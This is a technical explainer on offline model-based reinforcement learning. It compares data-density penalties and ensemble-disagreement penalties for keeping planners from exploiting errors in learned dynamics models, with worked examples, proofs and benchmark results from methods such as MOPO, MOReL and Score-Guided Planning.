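# Data Density and Model Disagreement as Signals for Cautious Planning

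## Why planning with a learned model needs a caution signal

In model-based planning, an agent, such as a robot or the software that runs a power grid, learns from records to predict how its surroundings respond to its actions, then uses those predictions to search for a course of action that ends well. Engineers use this method where trial and error is too risky, as in driving or medicine. But some of the predictions are wrong, and a search for the best predicted outcome tends to choose plans that depend on those errors. Researchers have proposed two main remedies. One keeps plans near situations that are common in the records. The other trains several predictors on the same records and penalizes plans on which they disagree.

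### Data, model and planner

Offline data is a fixed set of recorded transitions that the agent cannot add to. Each transition lists a state, the action taken there, the reward (a number that scores how well things went) and the state that followed. In the usual setting, described in *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020), one or more earlier controllers, called "behaviour policies", produced the records, and the new agent has to learn from those records without touching the real system. For a robot arm that lifts parcels onto a conveyor belt, the offline data might be six months of logs from an older, hand-written controller. If that controller always gripped parcels by the middle, the logs contain no example of a parcel lifted by its corner.

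A dynamics model, or world model, is a function fitted to such data that predicts the next state, or a compact encoding of it, from the current state and an action. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) warns against judging these models by how realistic their images look, because control depends on predicting rewards, risks and the effects of actions.

The planner proposes many sequences of actions, runs each through the dynamics model, adds up the predicted rewards and picks the sequence with the highest total. It executes only the first action, observes the result and searches again. Bista's sample planner draws 512 candidate sequences of 15 actions each, keeps the best tenth and draws a new batch around those. It does this for five rounds, so it evaluates 2,560 sequences for each movement of the arm. Instead of searching repeatedly, some systems train a policy, a fixed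 rule from states to actions, inside the dynamics model. They also optimise against the model's predictions, so they have the same problem.

### How a search finds the model's mistakes

Model error is the gap between what the dynamics model predicts and what happens. Errors that cancel out on average would be harmless for a single plan chosen in advance, but they can cause harm when a planner selects among plans by their predicted results, because it tends to pick plans whose predicted results are too good.

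Suppose a planner compares 100 plans, each worth 0, and picks the one its model scores highest. The model's scores are right on average, but they have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. According to *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026), the highest and lowest of 100 such scores differ by 5.015 on average. By symmetry, the highest score averages half of that, so the planner picks a plan that scores about 2.5 on average but is worth 0.

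Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, a term from Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). In their examples, which Ben-Haim reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019), the average overestimate is 0.85 standard deviations for three options and 1.54 for ten. It keeps growing slowly with the number of candidates, and would be roughly 3.5 standard deviations for 2,560 independent ones.

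The proof does not assume that the errors are normally distributed. The chosen plan scores at least as high as the truly best plan, or the planner would not have chosen it, but its true value is no higher. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the best plan's, which averages zero if the scores are unbiased. Errors that the plans share weaken the effect, because a mistake that raises every score equally does not change which plan is chosen. Plans scored by one dynamics model usually share some errors, so assuming a hundred independent draws may overstate the problem for a planner whose candidates are all similar.

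In this example the agent gets less than the model predicted but loses nothing, because no better plan was available. Suppose there is also a 101st plan, a familiar one that the model correctly scores at 1. The planner will almost never choose it, because the chance that all hundred worthless plans score below 1 is about 3 in 100 million. Real losses come from this sort of mixture, where the model scores some plans accurately and others inaccurately, and the search tends to choose the inaccurately scored ones.

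Model exploitation is a planner's tendency to choose plans that look good because the model is wrong about them. *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (2021) reports that in a simulated task where an agent must swing a ball on a string into a cup, the planner often tried to tunnel the ball through the cup's bottom. *RENEW* (2026), which proposes repairing dynamics models with human feedback, targets coarse violations of physics like this one because people spot them immediately and without effort.

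Could a better model end the problem? *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a mostly discouraging answer. The paper counts a model as exploitable if it ranks one policy above another while the real environment ranks them the other way round. It then proves that, on any reasonably rich set of policies, every model that fails to reproduce the real ranking in full contains such a reversal somewhere, leaving aside degenerate cases in which all policies score alike. (The proof covers finite sets of states and actions.)

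A reversal may be too small to matter, and the same paper bounds its size. Suppose each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, and the model's predicted probability of any event is off by at most 1 percentage point. If the agent effectively looks 10 steps ahead, one policy can't beat another by more than about 0.8 points out of a possible 10 in the model and also lose to it by more than that in reality. At 100 steps the limit is about 50 points out of 100, which guarantees very little.

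Short horizons do seem to help in practice. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted and actual returns on a task of swinging up a two-link pendulum, over three training runs with ten test episodes each, and found only small differences. The probable explanation given in the paper is that the planner looked only a short way ahead and replanned at every step. One task is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that exploitation is equally severe for every model, horizon and search.

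### Two stand-ins for model error

A planner cannot measure its model's error on an action it has not yet tried, because that would require knowing the action's real outcome. It therefore needs a caution signal, which is a proxy for the error that it can compute while planning.

A density signal measures how common a state, or a state-action pair, is in the training data. Engineers compute it from an estimated likelihood or from the distance to recorded points. For the parcel arm, a grip in the middle of a box scores as common and a grip on the corner scores as rare. Engineers call a state out-of-distribution when its score is beyond a stated cut-off, so the term means little unless they specify both the measure and the cut-off.

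A behaviour prior is a narrower, learned model of which actions the old controller took in each state, and it keeps plans close to those actions. This helps because, according to the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a policy that strays further from the one that collected the data ends up further outside the data, where model errors are more likely. But a behaviour prior judges the action given the state, so it can rate a motor command as ordinary even in a state that rarely occurs.

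An ensemble is a set of models trained from different random starts or on different resamples of the same data. The models should make similar predictions where the data is enough to determine the answer, but their predictions can differ elsewhere. A disagreement signal measures how much they differ at one state and action.

The scatter should reflect epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and shrinks with more data. If the arm has never lifted a wet parcel, its model's predictions for wet parcels are guesses, and data from a few hundred of them would make the predictions reliable. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the outcome itself. If the belt starts with an irregular jerk that throws a parcel left or right, ten thousand logged starts will give very precise odds, but the direction of the next throw will still be unpredictable.

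A planner can, in principle, distinguish randomness in outcomes from missing knowledge. In *IPD* (2026), each model in the ensemble predicts a spread of outcomes, which represents the randomness, while the differences between the models' predictions represent the missing knowledge.

Practitioners have tended to treat density and disagreement as substitutes. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a collection of practical lessons, suggests that engineers who cannot get uncertainty estimates should instead model the distribution of the training data and keep the planner within it. This advice is sound to the extent that the two signals flag the same states.

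### Penalties and thresholds

Both signals can enter planning through the same formula. For each step of a candidate plan, the planner takes the predicted reward and subtracts a weight times the signal:

$$\text{score of a plan} \;=\; \sum_{t} \big[\, \hat r(s_t, a_t) \;-\; \lambda\, u(s_t, a_t) \,\big]$$

Here $\hat r$ is the predicted reward for action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, $u$ is the signal, scaled so that higher values mean more doubt, and $\lambda$ sets how much doubt lowers the score. *Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients* (Suh, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses the same formulation but squares $u$, which can be either the variance of an ensemble or the distance to the data. Pessimism means scoring plans below their predicted value in proportion to some measure of doubt.

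In the example of the 101 plans, let $u$ be 1 for each of the hundred inaccurately scored plans and 0 for the familiar one, and set $\lambda$ to 3. A worthless plan then wins only if its score is too high by more than 4 standard deviations, and the chance that this happens for any of the hundred is about 0.3%. With $\lambda$ at 2, the chance is about 13%. If $u$ were 1 for all 101 plans, the penalty would not change their ranking, because it would lower every score by the same amount. A caution signal therefore helps only to the extent that it varies with the error from plan to plan.

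Yu and colleagues show that if $u$ never understates the model's error and $\lambda$ is large enough, the penalised score never exceeds the plan's true value, so the agent maximises a lower bound on its real performance. The required $\lambda$ can be very large. With rewards of at most 1 and a discount of 0.99 per step (each later step counts for 1% less), their general formula gives $\lambda = 99$. At that weight, an error of one percentage point in the predicted probabilities cancels practically the whole reward of that step. The condition on $u$ poses a harder problem, because nobody can check it without knowing the true dynamics. Yu and colleagues use heuristic estimates of the error in their own implementation. *WOMBET* (2026), which puts the penalty inside a planner that replans at every step, assumes that the ensemble's uncertainty is at least as large as the error.

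The alternative is a hard threshold. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) divides all state-action pairs into known and unknown. It alters the model so that an imagined plan that reaches an unknown pair is sent to HALT, a state it cannot leave, where it collects a large negative reward from then on. A pair counts as known only if the designer can guarantee that the model is accurate there, so some pairs that the model predicts accurately are classed as unknown, as Kidambi and colleagues acknowledge.

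Yu and colleagues see an advantage for the soft penalty here, because it lets an agent take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states. But a large enough false reward can outweigh the penalty. If the penalty for entering HALT is large enough, no imagined reward can make it worthwhile to cross the threshold.

*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) tests the penalty on a model of a four-legged robot. Without the penalty, the policy earned more imagined reward and visited more uncertain states. Increasing the penalty's weight narrowed the gap between imagined and simulated results but lowered the imagined reward. The predictions therefore became more trustworthy, but this does not show that the robot walked better.

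### Error, failure and harm

"Caution" can mean guarding against at least three things: model error (a wrong prediction), task failure (falling short of the goal), and harm (damage to people or property, whether or not the reward reflects it).

The parcel arm can produce a model error, a failed task or harm without the other two. Its model may mispredict how a loose label flutters without affecting the lift. The arm may drop a slippery pillow, as the model predicted it might, without breaking anything. Because the reward counts only parcels, the arm may also place a parcel on the belt on time but strike a worker's hand on the way, just as the model predicted. A perfect detector of model error would detect no error during that last movement.

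Published research supports this separation. *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* concludes that a model's fit to its data is not the main indicator of how well a planner performs with it, which makes sense if a few errors near the cup matter more than many elsewhere. On harm, the survey *World Models* (2026) notes that safety-critical uses impose constraints the agent must satisfy even when the model is wrong. Bista's sample code for safer planning subtracts separate terms from the reward for ensemble disagreement and for predicted costs such as collisions.

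Data density and model disagreement are both ways of guessing where a model is wrong, so how well they protect against failure or harm depends on how closely failure and harm follow from model error. Low density and high disagreement will often occur together, because sparse data does little to constrain a model's predictions. The question is when the two signals differ, and which one then tracks error, failure and harm more closely.

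## The case for staying where data is dense

Researchers who favour a density signal reason that the dynamics model is more reliable where more records constrain it. Where there are many records, few functions fit them all, so the model has little room to be wrong. Very different functions fit equally well where there are no records, and training cannot distinguish the good ones from the bad. In *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices*, Tumay, Sun and colleagues (2025) state explicitly that the density of the training data determines how reliable the model is.

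The simplest version needs only a count. Suppose 5% of mid-box grips slip. From 400 logged grips, the parcel arm's model would estimate that rate with a standard error of about 1 percentage point. From four, the standard error would be about 11 points, and the log would contain no slips four times out of five. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a count-based algorithm that estimates each transition probability from its frequency in the records and lowers the estimated value of state-action pairs that the records cover poorly.

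Another advantage of density is that an engineer can measure it without trusting the dynamics model. The distance from a proposed grip to the nearest logged grip is calculated from the logs alone, so the model's errors about corner grips don't affect it. Disagreement, however, depends on the models in doubt, which may all be wrong in the same way.

The independence is complete only for the first step of a plan, though. After that, the planner scores states that the dynamics model predicts. If the model wrongly predicts that a parcel held by its corner will swing back into the usual position, the next state will score as familiar and the plan will pass.

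Proofs that a density penalty protects an agent also assume a link between density and model error. In *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization*, Tumay, Huang and colleagues (2026) assume that the model's error at any point is at most a constant times the density penalty there, plus a remainder for error that persists even in dense regions. The constant depends on how smoothly the real system behaves and how flexible the model is. It could be small for an arm moving through free air, but where the physics changes abruptly, as when a parcel hits the edge of the belt, it could be so large that the guarantee is too loose to be of much use.

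### Measuring density and distance

Robots almost never visit exactly the same state twice, so engineers count near matches instead of exact ones. A kernel density estimate puts a small bump, usually a Gaussian, on every recorded point and averages the heights of the bumps:

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} K_h(x - x_i)$$

Here $x$ is the pair being scored, the $x_i$ are the $N$ recorded pairs, and $h$ sets the width of the bump $K_h$. A grip that lies under many bumps counts as common.

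A normalizing flow replaces the bumps with a neural network that can run in both directions. Training adjusts the network until it maps the data to roughly a standard Gaussian. To compute the density at a point, the engineer takes the Gaussian density at the network's output and multiplies it by how much the network stretches space around the point. In one dimension, if the network doubles lengths near a point and the Gaussian density at the output is 0.2, the original density is 0.4.

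Nearest-neighbour distance measures how far a point lies from its closest records, without fitting a model. It still requires a choice of units, such as how many centimetres of grip position equal one degree of wrist angle.

Any of these scores can become a penalty. Tumay, Huang and colleagues apply no penalty while the log density stays above a threshold. Below the threshold, the penalty reaches 0.76 after one unit and levels off at 1, and it is then multiplied by the weight $\lambda$. The cap matters because different estimators produce scores on very different scales. The team compared five estimators, including kernel estimates and two kinds of flow, on medical records and simulated robots. Where the dynamics were stable, estimators that better detected unfamiliar data generally led to better policies. Where the dynamics were uncertain, a crude estimator with a heavy penalty did better,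 which suggests that some of the benefit in those cases came from general caution.

Density can also guide which plans a search proposes. *Variational Inference MPC using Normalizing Flows and Out-of-Distribution Projection* (2022) uses a normalizing flow to propose robot control sequences suited to the start, the goal and the obstacles. In an unfamiliar environment, the method adjusts the environment description it gives the flow until it resembles the training environments, but still evaluates the resulting paths against the real obstacles. In simulations with a point robot and a quadrotor drone, it outperformed standard planners.

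### A familiar action in an unfamiliar state

An engineer also has to decide what should count as common. The joint density of a state and an action is the product of two factors:

$$p(s,a) = p(s)\,p(a \mid s)$$

The factor $p(s)$ is the density of the state, and $p(a \mid s)$ is how often the old controller chose that action in that state. A behaviour prior estimates the second factor.

Suppose 20% of the arm's records show a parcel gripped by the middle, and in 95% of those the old controller then lifted at normal speed. That grip and lift occur together in 19% of all records. Now suppose the arm holds a parcel by the corner, as in one record in a million. A network trained to imitate the old controller will probably still give the normal lift a 95% chance, because in nearly all its training data a lift followed a closed grip. The lift therefore gets the same score under the behaviour prior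 in both cases, while the joint density drops from 19% to about one in a million. State density, by contrast, doesn't detect unusual actions in common states, such as a triple-speed lift of a parcel gripped by the middle.

The joint density reflects both how unfamiliar a state is and how unusual an action is in that state, but it is less useful once the arm is already holding the corner. At that point $p(s)$ is equally low for every available action, so it cannot help rank them. The ranking depends on $p(a \mid s)$ and on the density of the states that follow, which pulls the plan back towards familiar states.

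*Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Anti-Exploration* (Srinivasan and Knottenbelt, 2024) presents MoMo, a method designed around this problem. MoMo trains a policy inside a single dynamics model, and a second network gives each state-action pair a certainty between 0 and 1. Training pushes the certainty towards 1 for recorded pairs and towards 0 for random actions in recorded states. Srinivasan and Knottenbelt warn that the network is a poor guide to behaviour in unrecorded states, because it is never trained on them. MoMo therefore multiplies the certainties along each imagined trajectory and cuts the trajectory off when the product falls below 0.95. If every certainty is 0.99, the cut-off comes at the sixth step. The cut-off relies on the same network, so it works only if certainty falls as states become unfamiliar.

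### Planning around the old controller's habits

*Model-Based Offline Planning* (Argenson and Dulac-Arnold, 2020) uses a behaviour prior to limit which plans the search considers. In its planner, MBOP, a network that imitates the old controller proposes an action from the state and the previous action. The planner adds random noise, blends the result with its plan from the previous time step, and computes the next state and reward with the dynamics model. It repeats this up to the planning horizon and adds an estimate of the reward after that point. It generates 100 or 1,000 candidate plans this way, averages them action by action with weights that grow exponentially with predicted reward, and executes the first action.

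MBOP trains several copies of each network but averages their reward predictions and never penalises their disagreement, so its protection comes mainly from the prior. Argenson and Dulac-Arnold tested this on D4RL, a public collection of recorded data from simulated robots. On data that mixed expert and mediocre runs, the halfcheetah, a two-legged runner, earned an average return of 12,851 with the prior, −334 when they replaced the prior with plain Gaussian noise, and 11,013 with imitation and no planning. The comparison probably overstates the prior's benefit, because the version without it kept the same narrow noise setting and the same 100 candidates, and may have failed partly because those candidates didn't include strong enough movements.

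The prior helps less as data accumulates, which fits the premise that sparse data makes a model untrustworthy. With 5,000 recorded steps from a simulated four-legged robot, MBOP scored 974 with the prior and 562 without it. With 500,000 steps, the scores were 995 and 994.

Imitating the old controller helps only if that controller performed well. On random-behaviour data from walker2d, a two-legged walker, MBOP scored higher without its prior (485 against 371, though with wide variation). It also scored lower than the ensemble method MOPO on data from many controllers of mixed quality, which Argenson and Dulac-Arnold attribute to its reliance on the imitated policy. A network that averages several controllers may propose actions that none of them would have taken.

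Zhan, Zhu and Xu (2021), in *Model-Based Offline Planning with Trajectory Pruning*, object that such a prior is too strict even on decent data. The old controller may never have tried the best actions, and a dynamics model can predict well in sparse regions if the underlying pattern is simple. Their planner, MOPP, draws actions from a wider band around the imitated one, keeps the most promising, and then discards plans on which an ensemble disagrees too much. It beat MBOP on 10 of 12 D4RL tasks, with 80.7 against 41.0 for walker2d on mediocre data, though it fell from 48.8 to 31.8 for the one-legged hopper. (D4RL scores run from 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert.)

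MOPP also uses a different kind of network, so its results cannot all be credited to the looser prior. A separate test by Zhan and colleagues supports a moderate position. Performance improved when they widened the band from 0.01 to 0.5, but collapsed at 1.0. At that width, most candidate plans strayed so far that the pruning step, which must keep at least a fifth of them, had too few good ones left. Even a planner that checks for disagreement benefited from staying fairly close to the old controller.

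### How distance becomes likelihood

Score-Guided Planning, or SGP, is the planner that Suh and colleagues built on the density signal. It applies the penalty to the joint state-action pair and measures doubt by a smoothed distance to the data:

$$d_\sigma(x)^2 = -\sigma^2 \log \sum_{i} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-x_i\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) + C$$

The exponentials make near points count far more than distant ones, and $C$ is a constant that keeps the result positive. For two recorded points at distances 1 and 3, with $\sigma = 1$, the formula gives 0.48, excluding $C$. As $\sigma$ shrinks, this value approaches 0.50, which is half the squared distance to the nearer point.

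This distance is a likelihood in disguise. Put a Gaussian bump of width $\sigma$ on every recorded point, as in a kernel density estimate, and call the resulting density $p_\sigma$. Take its logarithm and multiply by $-\sigma^2$. The factor $1/N$ and the height of the bumps are the same for every $x$, so they turn into additive constants, and what remains is the sum above:

$$-\sigma^2 \log p_\sigma(x) = d_\sigma(x)^2 + \text{constant}$$

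Constants do not affect which of two equally long plans scores higher, so a planner that penalises this distance also favours high likelihood.

The effect of the number of records depends on $\sigma$. If the logs hold a hundred copies of a pair instead of one, the squared distance falls by $\sigma^2 \ln 100$, or about $4.6\sigma^2$. At $\sigma = 1$ that is a large reduction. At $\sigma = 0.01$ it is about 0.0005, so a grip logged once looks almost as safe as one logged a hundred times. But if a parcel slips at random, one logged grip is very little evidence of how likely it is to slip.

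Distance also gives a bound on model error, provided the error cannot change too quickly from place to place. Let $e(x)$ be the error at $x$, let $x_c$ be the nearest recorded pair, and let $L_e$ be the most that the error can change per unit of distance (its Lipschitz constant). Then

$$e(x) \;\le\; e(x_c) + L_e\,\|x - x_c\| \;\le\; e(x_c) + \sqrt{2}\,L_e\sqrt{d_\sigma(x)^2 + \sigma^2\log N - C}$$

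If the error at the nearest record is 0.01, $L_e$ is 0.5 and the distance from that record to $x$ is 0.2, the error at $x$ is at most 0.11. The smoothed bound on the right is looser, rising to 0.29 with a million records, $\sigma = 0.1$ and only one record close enough to matter.

Nobody knows $L_e$ in advance, because it describes the gap between the model and the real system. Suh and colleagues suggest estimating it by dividing the difference in error between pairs of recorded points by the distance between them. They see this as an advantage over ensembles, for which they know of no comparably simple analysis. But the estimate uses only recorded points, so it would not reflect an abrupt change in the physics elsewhere.

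### Why the search returns to the data

SGP improves a plan by gradient steps. It calculates how a small change in each action would change the plan's score, adjusts all the actions at once, and repeats. This suits problems with thousands of variables, where random sampling rarely finds a good plan, but it requires a penalty whose gradient points in a useful direction.

For the smoothed distance, it does. Setting the slope of $d_\sigma^2$ to zero gives

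$$x = \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad w_i \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-x_i\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

so a search that minimises only the penalty comes to rest at a weighted average of the recorded points, in which the nearest count most. As $\sigma$ shrinks, almost all the weight falls on the single nearest record and the search lands on it. Suh and colleagues prove that this happens with probability 1 from a random start, given suitable step sizes. They call the property data stability.

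Ensemble variance does not provide the same assurance. With two models, the variance is a quarter of the squared difference between their predictions, so it is zero wherever their curves cross. Two curves can cross far from any data, and a gradient search that starts nearby will stop at the crossing, where the estimated uncertainty is zero. The curves of a larger ensemble seldom all cross at one point, but their variance can still dip between records.

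Summing over a million records at every step would be slow, so SGP trains a network to output the slope of the log density, known as the score. Training adds noise to a recorded pair and teaches the network to output the direction back to the original. Suh and colleagues learn the score directly instead of learning the density and differentiating it, because a function with a small error can have a large error in its slope. For example, adding 0.01 sin(1,000x) to a function changes its value by at most 0.01 but its slope by up to 10.

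### How Score-Guided Planning performed

In the cart-pole task, a cart must swing a hanging pole upright by moving back and forth. Suh and colleagues recorded a million transitions in a limited region and planned 60 steps ahead. Without a penalty, the planner left the region and the real swing-up failed. SGP stayed inside the region and succeeded, and it performed much better in the real swing-up than planners that penalised the variance of six models. These ensemble planners eventually did better with random sampling than with gradients, as one would expect if the variance has misleading local minima that sampling can escape.

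In the pixel task, the planner moves a dot around a 32-by-32 image. Each action is also a 32-by-32 image, so a 15-step plan has 15,360 variables. The unpenalised planner predicted a cost of 0.8 and incurred 1,862, a plain case of model exploitation. SGP predicted 88 and incurred 125. With an ensemble penalty, the planner using gradient search predicted 4,032 and incurred 1,380, while the one using sampling predicted 2,245 and incurred 2,902. The ensemble planners therefore failed to find a good plan even by their own model's predictions. This is good evidence that disagreement is hard to search over in high dimensions, but little evidence about whether disagreement tracks model error.

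The box-pushing test used a real robot and only 750 transitions from about 100 demonstrations. The model predicted the positions of markers fixed to the box, so the distances between them should have stayed constant. Without a penalty, plans distorted these distances, while SGP's penalty preserved them. Over five trials for each of three goals, SGP's average final cost was between 7.7 and 9.1, against 36 to 61 without the penalty. The comparison did not include an ensemble, so it shows only that penalising distance from the data works better than using no penalty.

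D4RL provides the broadest comparison. The table gives the average scores Suh and colleagues report for MBOP's behaviour prior, MOPO's ensemble penalty and SGP's distance penalty.

| Recorded data | Robot | MBOP | MOPO | SGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | halfcheetah | 6.3 | 35.4 | 31.3 |
| Random | hopper | 10.8 | 11.7 | 12.3 |
| Random | walker2d | 8.1 | 13.6 | 15.6 |
| Medium | halfcheetah | 44.6 | 42.3 | 46.6 |
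| Medium | hopper | 48.8 | 28.0 | 60.6 |
| Medium | walker2d | 41.0 | 17.8 | 36.2 |
| Medium-expert | halfcheetah | 105.9 | 63.3 | 61.6 |
| Medium-expert | hopper | 55.1 | 23.7 | 109.2 |
| Medium-expert | walker2d | 70.2 | 44.6 | 103.0 |

SGP has a higher average than MOPO on seven of the nine tasks. MOPO did better on the halfcheetah with random data and with medium-expert data, although the medium-expert gap is tiny compared with MOPO's spread of 38 points. SGP's largest lead, on the hopper with medium-expert data, is the least certain, because Argenson and Dulac-Arnold list MOPO at 51.7 on that task while Srinivasan and Knottenbelt list it at 111.9. The higher score would put MOPO ahead of SGP.

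MOPO and SGP differ in more than their caution signal, since MOPO trains a policy inside its model while SGP makes a new five-step plan at every time step. A distance penalty also doesn't guarantee a good planner. On walker2d with medium data, imitating the recorded data scored 75.3, about twice SGP's result.

### Later distance penalties

MoMo scores higher than MOPO on 11 of 12 D4RL locomotion tasks in Srinivasan and Knottenbelt's table. Its average lead over MOBILE, a more recent method that draws its penalty from several dynamics models, is small (80.9 against 78.9). Much of the gap between older density and ensemble methods may therefore reflect general progress in the field.

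When Srinivasan and Knottenbelt removed the distance penalty from MoMo's value estimates but kept its other safeguards, the total score fell by 12.5%, although scores rose on random data from the halfcheetah and the hopper. They also note that the same settings worked for every locomotion task because certainty always lies between 0 and 1, whereas ensemble disagreement varies in scale from task to task and requires retuning.

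*From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (Wanjari, 2026) adds a nearest-neighbour penalty to implicit Q-learning, which learns the long-run value of actions directly from the records, without a dynamics model or planner. Before training, the program measures each recorded pair's average distance to its ten nearest neighbours. The 30% of pairs with the smallest average distances keep their full reward, and the penalty for the rest increases with their distance. On hopper data of mixed quality, the average score over five training runs rose from 80.1 to 98.9, and the spread between runs fell from 21.8 to 5.3. The changes for halfcheetah and walker2d were within the noise.

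Wanjari also trained the method on hospital records of sepsis patients, where each action is one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. Overall agreement with the clinicians fell from 68.7% to 64.2%, but agreement in the last steps of treatment rose from 75.0% to 86.4%. Those steps include patients who died as well as those who recovered, so agreement is at best loosely related to good care. The learned policy's choices also scored slightly higher than the clinicians', but the scores came from the same training as the policy. The study doesn't measure what would have happened to patients treated under the learned policy.

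Wanjari's proof shows that subtracting a large enough multiple of the distance to the data from an action's estimated value keeps the estimate below the true value, if both change smoothly. But the program applies its penalty only to recorded pairs, whose distance to the data is zero by the proof's definition. It penalises isolation within the records. The hopper results suggest that this helps, but the proof's guarantee for unrecorded actions does not carry over to the program.

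### The price of never extrapolating

The main drawback, which Suh and colleagues acknowledge, is that their method discourages extrapolation by design, even when the networks have learned a pattern that holds beyond the data. They add that each planning iteration takes one to two seconds, which is too slow for many robots, and that they did not study systems with random outcomes.

The restriction applies to single steps, so a planner can still combine familiar steps into a new route. In one test, half the demonstrations ran from bottom left to top right and the other half from top left to bottom right. SGP joined parts of both kinds to travel from bottom left to bottom right, a route no demonstration contained.

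Suh and colleagues built a flat world with a hole in the data to show a case where extrapolation does harm. Outside the hole, the agent moves exactly as commanded. Inside it, commands have no effect, much as a car's wheels might spin in a pit that every recorded driver had avoided. The models in an ensemble all learn the simple rule from outside the hole and apply it inside. Because they agree, a planner that penalises their variance drives straight in and gets stuck. SGP goes round the hole because its plan never leaves the data. The Lipschitz bound doesn't explain this success, since the error jumps at the hole's edge and slopes measured between recorded points would not reveal the jump.

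Even here, the penalty weight had to suit the task. When it was too low, SGP also entered the hole, and when it was too high, SGP hardly moved towards the goal. If there had been ordinary, unlogged floor in place of the hole, SGP would still have made its detour, even though the ensemble's straight line would have been the better plan.

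## The case for penalising disagreement among models

A disagreement signal should prevent wasteful detours like the one around ordinary, unlogged floor, because the models agree there and their predictions are correct. Researchers who favour disagreement therefore want the planner to avoid predictions that the data doesn't settle, and they treat a state's rarity as at most a clue that a prediction is unsettled.

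Yu and colleagues designed MOPO on this principle. Its estimate of the error depends on the model, so it need not penalise every unfamiliar state and action equally. Kidambi and colleagues add that whether a designer can vouch for a prediction depends on having enough nearby records and on how the model represents the problem. A representation based on physics, for instance, can justify predictions further from the records.

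Suppose the parcel arm's logs show that the belt carries a parcel 0.5 metres in one second, 1 metre in two and 1.5 metres in three. A model that can only represent straight lines must predict 2.5 metres at five seconds, although no record is that long. A more flexible model could also fit the curve 0.5t + 0.1(t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3), which matches all three records exactly but gives 4.9 metres at five seconds. The density of the data at five seconds is the same for both models, but more of the functions available to the flexible model fit the records. A density signal does not measure this difference.

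### Why the members of an ensemble agree

MOReL trains four networks on the same records to predict how the state will change. Each starts from different random weights and receives the records in a different order. Training moves every network's predictions towards the recorded outcomes, which also moves them towards each other. If two networks each predict the result of a logged lift to within 1 cm, their predictions cannot be more than 2 cm apart. Far from the records, training does not pull the predictions together, and they depend partly on each network's random starting weights.

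If two models predict landing points 10 cm apart for the same parcel, at least one of them must be wrong by 5 cm or more. A large disagreement therefore guarantees a large error in at least one member of the ensemble, although the ensemble's average may still be right. Low data density doesn't guarantee that any model is wrong. Models can still agree on a wrong prediction, as they did at the hole in the flat world.

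In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) train an ensemble on records from a slot machine with two arms. The records cover only one arm, which pays out half the time. The ensemble's estimates of that arm's payout rate cluster around 0.5. Its estimates for the other arm scatter about ten times as widely, because the records contain no information about that arm's payout rate.

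### MOReL's threshold

MOReL measures disagreement by the largest gap between any two members' predictions:

$$\text{disc}(s,a) = \max_{i,j}\, \lVert f_i(s,a) - f_j(s,a) \rVert$$

If the gap exceeds a threshold the designer tunes, the pair counts as unknown and the imagined plan goes to HALT. Comparing four models two at a time gives six gaps, so a single outlying model is enough to make a pair unknown.

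Kidambi and colleagues prove how much this caution can cost. With perfect planning and so much data that the model is accurate on every known pair, the learned policy falls short of the best possible one by at most

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{T}\big]$$

Here rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, $\gamma$ is the discount per step, and $T$ is the step at which the best policy first reaches an unknown pair in the real system. With $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, returns lie between −100 and 100. The bound is then about 73 if the best policy first reaches an unknown pair at step 100, and about 1.3 if it does so at step 500.

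Earlier guarantees required the best policy to keep to state-action pairs that appear in the data. MOReL's guarantee requires only that it keep to pairs where the designer can be confident the model is accurate, which can include pairs missing from the data. According to Kidambi and colleagues, no other method using the same data can improve on this guarantee by more than a logarithmic factor in the worst case.

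The theory defines "known" by the model's distance from the true dynamics, but the program uses disagreement among models. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a guarantee for a variant of MOReL whose known set is easier to construct and closer to the disagreement test.

In simulation, Kidambi and colleagues compared MOReL with the same training procedure without its safeguard. The version without it often did as well as the best earlier methods that use no dynamics model. But on the hopper, halfcheetah and walker2d tasks, its real performance could fall sharply after a few hundred rounds of training, which suggests that the policy had begun to exploit the model. MOReL improved almost steadily, and the return it predicted never exceeded the real return by much.

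### MOPO's bound

For a signal $u$ that never understates the model's error, Yu and colleagues prove not only the lower bound on real performance but also how good the resulting policy must be. Let $J(\pi)$ be the real return of a policy $\pi$, and let $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ be the discounted sum of $u$ along the path that the model predicts for it. The policy $\hat\pi$ that MOPO selects then satisfies

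$$J(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \max_{\pi}\,\big[\,J(\pi) - 2\lambda\,\epsilon_u(\pi)\,\big]$$

The proof begins by comparing the predicted return $\hat J(\pi)$ with the real one. Imagine that the agent follows $\pi$ inside the model for some number of steps and then switches to the real system. Postponing the switch by one step changes the expected return only through the model's error at that step. Adding up these changes shows that $\hat J(\pi)$ and $J(\pi)$ differ by at most $\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi)$. With $\tilde J(\pi) = \hat J(\pi) - \lambda\epsilon_u(\pi)$ as the penalised return, the rest takes one line:

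$$J(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \tilde J(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \tilde J(\pi) \;=\; \hat J(\pi) - \lambda\epsilon_u(\pi) \;\ge\; J(\pi) - 2\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi)$$

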